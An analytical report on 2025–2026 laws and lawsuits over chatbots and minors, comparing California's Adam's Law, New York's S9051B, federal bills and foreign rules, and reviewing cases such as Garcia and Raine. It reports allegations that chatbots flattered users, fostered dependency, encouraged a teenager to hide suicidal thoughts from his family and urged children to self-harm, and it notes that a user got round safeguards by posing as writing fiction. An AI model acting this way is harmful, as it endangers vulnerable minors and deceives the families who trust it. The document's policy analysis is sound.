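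The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* reports unanimous support for an amended version of the bill. According to the office of Senator John Curtis, one of the bill's sponsors, the additions would require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are AI, and would bar companies from giving minors obscene material or materially assisting a suicide. If a minor asked about committing suicide, the company would have to tell a parent as soon as feasible. This threshold is much lower than California's, which is a credible and imminent threat, and the senator's summary mentions no exception for minors whose homes are dangerous. Some of these ideas come from the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a separate bill that also includes independent audits.

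In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a similar mix of defaults and parental control in draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. Companies would have to identify likely minors, move them to a special mode and let them appeal. They would need a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and guardians could limit use. The draft would also forbid companies from designing such services with the goal of replacing social contact or making users dependent. This ban comes closer to regulating the pursuit of engagement than anything in the American texts, though a regulator would need evidence of the company's intent.

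### New York's ban on twelve kinds of feature

New York's S9051B, by contrast, bars a company from offering any of twelve "unsafe" features to anyone in the state unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The table compares each feature with the closest rule in Adam's Law.

| A chatbot may not, in New York | Nearest rule in California |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions | Similar |
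| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Covers romance and claims of a special relationship |
| Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals | None on opinions |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Only excessive praise |
| Raise the user's emotions without being asked | None |
| Use health or personal information from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Memory off unless a parent turns it on |
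| Deceive minors about being a machine | Regular notices that it is AI |
| Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies | None |
| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Similar |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Similar |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | None |
| Produce sexually explicit material | Similar |

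Parents in New York could not override this restriction. A 17-year-old in Brooklyn could not have a chatbot remember her anxiety about exams even if her mother agreed, whereas in California her mother could turn that feature on.

The bill's most unusual rule limits the use of personal information. The chatbot may not use anything it learned about the user more than 12 hours ago, even in the same session, or anything it learned in a previous session, however recent. The bill does not define a session, so if a boy closes the app for ten minutes, the chatbot may no longer be allowed to use what he told it about his parents' divorce.

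This would prevent a chatbot from using what a child confided earlier to draw them back. But it also covers useful information, such as a pupil's dyslexia or an earlier mention of self-harm. California exempts information needed for a child's safety, while New York's text does not.

The ban on putting engagement ahead of guardrails is narrow. A teaser at the end of a homework answer prolongs use without breaching any guardrail, so it would probably be lawful.

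Until the attorney general's regulations apply, the age rules let a company accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. The company must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must normally delete the information as soon as the check is over. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

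### One conversation under both laws

Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks a general-purpose chatbot what to text after quarrelling with her best friend, who told other people a secret. Suppose also that California's main duties and S9051B are in force, and that the company treats her as a minor.

In either state, the chatbot can help her draft the message and suggest that she talk to her mother or a teacher. If it tells her it was hurt on her behalf, it breaks New York's rule, and California expects the company to take reasonable measures to prevent such claims.

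Smaller differences in wording matter more. "I think you should apologise" is harmless in California, but in New York it is an output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, so "An apology often helps" would be safer there. Telling the user that she handled one part of the quarrel well is proportionate praise in California, but in New York the company would have to decide whether it was flattery.

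The chatbot might then ask how she is feeling, as a good counsellor probably would. California allows this, but New York forbids emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user asked, and she asked only for help with a text message.

Suppose a minor tells a chatbot about a quarrel on Monday and returns on Tuesday. In California, the chatbot will not remember the quarrel unless a parent has turned memory on. In New York, it may not use what she said on Monday at all, though she can tell it again. If she has already spent two hours studying with it that day, California's default will lock her out, while New York sets no time limit.

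New York's text would make chatbots less warm but let a child use them all night, while California's would allow somewhat more warmth but limit her to two hours. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support for New York's approach, because warmth increased adults' attachment without first increasing their use. But a ban on asking an upset child how she feels goes well beyond what that trial can justify.

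### Similar rules abroad

Australia also makes access depend on age, but its rules concern content. The online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. The codes require AI companion services that could produce sexual, self-harm or similar material to keep it from children, using age checks where the risk is high. A chatbot that flattered a 15-year-old and talked to her until three in the morning would not break these rules if the conversation contained no such material.

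The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act likewise requires services within its scope to use effective age checks before showing pornography or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share characters with each other. That left out some chatbots that only talk to one person. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That extension would not address dependency, because flattery and long sessions are legal.

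Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited any AI system from exploiting a person's vulnerability because of age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This could in principle apply to a chatbot that begged a child to keep chatting. A regulator would have to show the distortion and the likely harm, which would be difficult because the evidence on minors is limited.

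### Keeping minors out

The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions. On the day it took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. New users would also have to prove they were adults, and companies would have to repeat the checks periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough. The bill accepts age information from a phone or app store only if it comes from a verified identity document, so California's age signal in its basic form would not qualify either. The bill also allows other commercially reasonable methods, which might include estimating age from the user's face.

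If the bill's definition of an AI companion covered ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to block all its American users until they passed an age check. OpenAI would more likely try to avoid the definition by making the standard version less personal and keeping a warmer one for verified adults. Teenagers could then still use the chatbot for homework, so the bill could change general-purpose chatbots considerably without excluding anyone from them.

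The amended GUARD Act, which the U.S. Congress printed alongside the original text in May, would subject companies to civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original. It would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or induces them to attempt suicide. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April.

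California came close to a similar rule in 2025, when the legislature passed AB 1064. The bill would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage certain harms, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which a later legislative analysis reproduces, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared that the bill would in effect ban minors from using the technology. Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which addresses many of the same harms but still allows companies to let minors use their chatbots.

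In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents agree.

### Notices and reminders

The earliest and lightest rules require companies to inform users. California's SB 243, which became law on 13 October 2025, requires companies to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them of this and suggest a break every three hours (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). Companies also need protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

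The U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025) would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is AI. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026), the version that went through committee in March would also require the chatbot to advise a break after three hours of continuous chatting and forbid it to pose as a doctor or therapist.

Three hours is a long time, and these reminders would miss a teenager who opens the app often but briefly.

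Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has generally required notices that a chatbot is AI. These notices are fair and easy to provide, but they are unlikely to do much about attachment, since some attached users already know that the chatbot isn't real. The senators behind the GUARD Act also seem less confident than before that repeating the notice helps. Their original bill required one every 30 minutes, but the amended bill requires one only at the start of each conversation.

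### Prospects in Congress

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. The package includes the SAFE BOTs Act and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, parts on privacy, gaming and data brokers. It also provides for a study of chatbots and minors' mental health (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would be useful because little research covers the subject.

The package then stalled. The Office of Representative Lieu's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), a news report on his website, described the House and Senate as at an impasse over which child-safety proposal to support. Bernard's *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (2026) cited reports that the package faced long odds in the Senate. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills of its own, including the CHATBOT Act. Law360's *Senate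 Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that by mid-November senators were hoping to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill. The measure already in the Senate's amendment concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, not chatbots. None of the chatbot bills appears to have become law, and any not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

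State laws will therefore set the rules for now, and they would still matter if Congress acted. The text of the GUARD Act preserves any state law that is at least as protective, although MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) suggests that the act could override state laws. The CHATBOT Act similarly allows states to give children greater protection.

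### Objections and replies

Critics object that some central terms are vague. A company cannot easily predict whether a court will find praise "disproportionate to the context" or a reply sycophantic. A company with millions of conversations also has to rely on software to detect flattery, and the AI judge in the EUDAIMONIA study often disagreed with people about what counts as flattery. California's law handles this better than New York's because it requires reasonable measures and does not treat each flattering reply as a violation. New York's attorney general could clarify the terms through regulations, but in the meantime a cautious company might make its chatbot curt with anyone who hasn't proved their age.

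Another worry is that children will lose a good tutor. ITIF argues for targeted safeguards that do not cut children off from beneficial tools, and Newsom made much the same point in his veto message. Supporters of Adam's Law can reply that it lets teenagers keep using chatbots and lets parents lift the time limits. But a pupil whose parents never link an account is stuck with the two-hour limit, and she may be the one who most needs free help with her homework. The law would be fairer if time in a study mode did not count towards the limit, although children would then have a reason to disguise their chats as schoolwork.

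Civil-liberties groups object to how much control some bills give parents or the government. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". Senator Ted Cruz, who co-wrote it, says it would let parents oversee their children's use and protect them from harmful content. Both descriptions are partly right. Parents could adjust most settings, but every family would have to use the same consent system, and a 17-year-old could not open an account without it. The power to read whole conversations is the hardest part to defend because it would reduce teenagers' privacy.

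Age checks also burden adults, though how much varies greatly between these measures. California relies first on a signal from the phone, which most adults will hardly notice, and New York requires an alternative to identity documents. The GUARD Act would freeze accounts until their owners proved their age. General objections to age checks are therefore much stronger against the GUARD Act than against Adam's Law. Opponents have also begun to raise constitutional arguments, which courts will have to settle.

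The most practical objection is that teenagers will move to services that ignore the rules. A strict law binds OpenAI, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, more effectively than an obscure app run from abroad or a free model on a teenager's own laptop. ITIF adds that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Supporters answer that large companies serve most young users, as the Pew figures show. State Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote Adam's Law, expects it to become a "national blueprint", which would reduce the differences between state laws if other states copied it.

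How many teenagers leave a chatbot will probably depend on what a law takes away. They have little reason to switch if they lose push notifications and compliments, but good reason if they are locked out at seven in the evening with an essay due, and they may not consider safety when choosing a replacement.

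## Lawsuits over chatbot design and challenges to the laws

Most duties in the new chatbot laws have not taken effect yet, so families and states are suing under much older rules. Families argue that a chatbot is a defective product, while states mostly argue that its maker misled parents about safety. The companies reply that a chatbot's words are speech, an argument that could also be used against the new laws.

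| Case | Product | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Companion app | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | General-purpose chatbot | Pending, grouped with similar cases |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Companion app | Pending, but the company is bankrupt |
| Florida v. OpenAI | General-purpose chatbot | State asked in September 2026 for an order keeping minors off ChatGPT |
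| Eight other states v. OpenAI | General-purpose chatbot | Filed separately in October 2026 |

None of these cases is known to have produced a finding that a chatbot's design harmed a child. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win, so a refusal to dismiss does not establish what happened.

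### What a plaintiff has to prove

Product liability law lets people sue over injuries caused by defective products, such as a soda bottle that explodes in someone's hand. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes three usual claims, which are that the maker produced an item badly, designed it badly or failed to warn of its risks. Chatbot cases rely on the last two. Plaintiffs must show that the maker was careless to win a negligence claim, but under strict liability they need to show only that the product was defective and caused the injury.

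In California, where the Raine family sued, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A chatbot that answers a goodbye by hinting at "one more thing" would be hard to defend under this second test, because users would lose nothing if the hint were removed. Persistent memory would be easier to defend, since it also helps with tutoring.

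In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately warn of it, and that a warning would have made a difference. Warning a parent may be more useful than warning a teenager who is already attached to the chatbot.

To establish causation, a family has to prove that the chatbot's design contributed substantially to their child's injury, but not that chatbots make the average teenager dependent. Chat logs help because they record every reply, but they cannot show what the child would have done with a more cautious chatbot. Many courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. The lack of experimental trials on minors probably helps the companies, because they can argue that the child's despair led to the heavy use.

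### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many of them with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with the character.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. Law professor Eric Goldman's critical blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, goes through the ruling claim by claim. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than its ideas or expressions. She held that, on the facts alleged, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. For the warning claim, it was enough that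 Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Goldman calls the line between the app's defects and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is stronger for some features than for others. A missing age check or a midnight notification is a matter of design whatever the characters say, while a declaration of love is plainly expression. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it consists of words but can result from training that rewards approval in every conversation. A plaintiff could call the reward model the defect without objecting to any particular sentence. The company could reply that choosing how its chatbot talks is an editorial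 decision, like a magazine choosing its tone.

The case ended before reaching a jury. Clare Duffy reported for CNN that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement. A settlement is not an admission or finding of liability, and a company may settle a weak case against it to avoid a trial.

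Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives them an example. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the ruling extended courts' design-based reasoning about social media to a chatbot.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was confiding suicidal thoughts to it, and he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

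The Raines allege that OpenAI gave ChatGPT human-like language and false empathy, which made people use it more and grow attached to it. They also allege that the company removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, told the model to assume good intentions, and did nothing when its monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family and gave him dangerous information.

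The family argues that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by having it block conversations about self-harm, as it already can with requests for copyrighted material. The comparison shows that the safeguard was feasible, but not that it would have been safer in every case. Ending a conversation stops dangerous replies, but it may also cut off a teenager who has told nobody else. A jury might find it easier to criticise a chatbot for discouraging a boy from speaking to his mother, because doing so has no benefit to weigh against the risk.

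OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 court response, it said that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, found information elsewhere, got around safeguards by pretending to write about a character, and broke the terms of use. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

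Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, but ChatGPT could still have made his condition worse. The hundred referrals could also support either side, because they are evidence both that some safeguards worked and that the system had many signs of danger while the conversations continued.

The argument about the terms of use seems weaker, because makers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning. It gave a similar figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimates came after Adam's death, so the family would still have to show what the company knew before he died.

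On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged outside the case that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It has also admitted that a GPT-4o update was sycophantic, but it released that update about two weeks after Adam died, so the Raines would need separate evidence about the versions he used.

In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine, in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Only two of the eight cases described in the motion involved minors, Adam and a 17-year-old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco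 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

More cases may join them. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old ChatGPT user. Raine was still pending in December 2026, with no known verdict.

### The states' lawsuits

A state can often win penalties under consumer-protection law by showing that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly. It usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' claims.

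On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleges that Character.AI's maker marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. It also alleges that the company enticed children with characters from shows such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The state makes five claims and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation.

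A less heavily redacted version of the complaint appeared in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that this version describes conversations from 2025, some with children, in which chatbots allegedly urged users to starve or hurt themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour, but the test was short and took place after the company had added safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

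Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates the case. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company but lets a state continue to enforce its laws, though not necessarily collect a penalty. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and users' data in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they worry that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors, which Character.AI adopted voluntarily. The states' own investigation had identified potential violations, which are not court findings.

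The suits against OpenAI matter more for general-purpose chatbots. Florida sued in June 2026, and a federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and limit its human-like features while the case continues, according to Scribner (2026, *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*). It also wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval of their safeguards. The order would apply before a trial had established anything, and limiting human-like features would affect teenagers much less than barring them from ChatGPT.

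On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, including to parents. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

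A state might win one of these suits by showing that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe while knowing that some young users could not stop using it. The state would need evidence of what the company knew, but might not have to prove how many such users there were.

### The federal inquiry and internal documents

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they handle the risks of chatbots that act as companions. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do to protect children.

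The inquiry is a study under the commission's power to demand information, so it does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years, and a chatbot company could release dozens of models in that time. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff did not report until September 2024.

Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents, but few about chatbot engagement appear to be public so far. In Garcia, the plaintiff cited 2021 warnings from Google employees that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Conway accepted this as support for the claim that Google knew of a defect, though Google had no chance at that stage to show how it had responded. In the bankruptcy case, the states cited Kentucky's description of company records showing more than 21.6 million American accounts (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI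 Bankruptcy* (2026)). This figure is evidence of the service's scale but doesn't show that the company intended to make anyone dependent.

The most useful documents would show what a company knew about a feature and what it did next. In the ChatGPT cases, these might include A/B test results on how often teenagers returned and how late they stayed up, as well as records of any concerns staff raised. The reported dispute over HH, the GPT-4o candidate that users returned to more often, suggests that OpenAI has such records.

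### What the social media verdicts mean for chatbots

Two juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said their addictive design had damaged her mental health. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

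The Los Angeles case was one of the trials that Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Mass Tort Cases to Highlight 2026 Trial Schedule* (2025) called bellwethers, test cases that help both sides judge what similar claims are worth. It shows that a jury can find that an app's design harmed someone, even though scientists still disagree about social media's average effects. But a jury's verdict is not a precedent, and each chatbot plaintiff will still have to prove that the product's design caused the harm.

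The reasoning applies most clearly to features that chatbots share with social media, such as notifications. It is less certain to apply to praise or claims of friendship, which are part of what the chatbot says. Federal law largely protects social media companies from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot company would find that protection harder to claim because its own model writes the replies.

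New Mexico's case is a closer model for the states suing OpenAI than for the Raines. It concerned what Meta told the public about safety and how it protected children from sexual exploitation, so the $375 million is little evidence of whether engagement-driven design causes dependency. Meta's August settlement with other states may have a more direct influence, because it shows a lawsuit can produce default time limits without a new law.

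### Whether chatbot output is speech

Character.AI's main defence in Garcia was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court-awarded damages. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company cited many cases in which courts had dismissed claims that films, music or other media led a minor to suicide or homicide. It also argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

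Conway said that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. However, she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. She left the question of whether the output is speech for later evidence, and because of the settlement, she will not decide it in this case.

Free-speech groups think the judge should have readily recognised chatbot output as speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises her analysis as cursory, and Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition. They have a good point about the words, because a state that forbade chatbots to discuss same-sex marriage would restrict what people can read, whoever or whatever composed the sentences.

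But treating a chatbot's output as speech would not settle every claim. A court could protect what a chatbot says about a subject and still hold the company responsible for ignoring its own suicide alerts or sending notifications at two in the morning. Claims about flattery would be harder to separate from what the chatbot says.

Goldman also cites a ruling for the companies in a case about Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. The court thought that "addictive" was just another way of calling its features engaging, and that speech does not lose protection by being effective. This is a fair answer to a complaint about long sessions alone, but it is less convincing if a plaintiff can show that a child repeatedly tried to stop, lost sleep and missed school, which goes well beyond enjoying a product.

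### Challenges to age checks

In June 2025, five weeks after the Garcia ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton. The law requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The court reasoned that minors have no right to such material and that checking adults' ages burdens their speech only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The challengers wanted strict scrutiny, which is far harder for a law to survive.

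The ruling would probably support a law requiring an age check before ChatGPT produced erotica. It gives much less support for checking the age of everyone who wants help with chemistry, because minors have a right to that help. A general-purpose chatbot offers both in the same window, so a law that requires age checks only for sexual material would be legally safer than one that requires them for the whole product.

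Lower courts have since differed over how far states can go. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked a Texas law that required age checks and parental consent for app downloads. In the opinion, available on FindLaw, the judge compared the law to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door. Texas appealed, according to the National Law Review. But in June 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt and oppose such laws, see this as a sign that courts are extending the reasoning in Paxton beyond pornography.

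The federal GUARD Act would make every user of a companion account prove their age, so it fits the bookstore analogy in the Texas opinion more closely than California's law does.

### Challenges to rules on features and notices

Laws that forbid particular features face a separate problem, because a feature can be part of how a company communicates. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against social media features that companies know can be harmful, finding that it covered too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). California has so far had more success defending its limits on personalised feeds for minors. It had won a preliminary ruling before Meta, Google and TikTok brought new challenges in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access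 Law* (2025).

A year later, the technology trade group NetChoice sued New York over the state's social media law for children and also sued Vermont (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

Laws that require notices can be challenged as compelled speech. In a suit against Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) argues that a state cannot make social media companies display its preferred warning, and notes that a judge has blocked a similar rule in Colorado. A required notice that ChatGPT is an AI should be easier to defend, because courts are more willing to let states require statements of undisputed fact. A warning that ChatGPT causes dependency in children would be easier to attack, because there is little research on minors.

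No one appears to have sued yet to challenge any of the 2026 laws protecting minors from chatbots. The closest case is xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of how far states can regulate AI. Companies may be waiting until the chatbot laws are close to taking effect, since xAI sued only days before Minnesota's ban took effect.

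New York's S9051B looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge than California's Adam's Law. It bars a chatbot from giving a minor a personal opinion, which restricts what the chatbot may say on almost any subject. California's limits on notifications and session length apply regardless of topic, so a court could uphold them even if it decided that all chatbot output is speech. The two-hour session limit would still need a good justification, because it stops a child from reading further answers.
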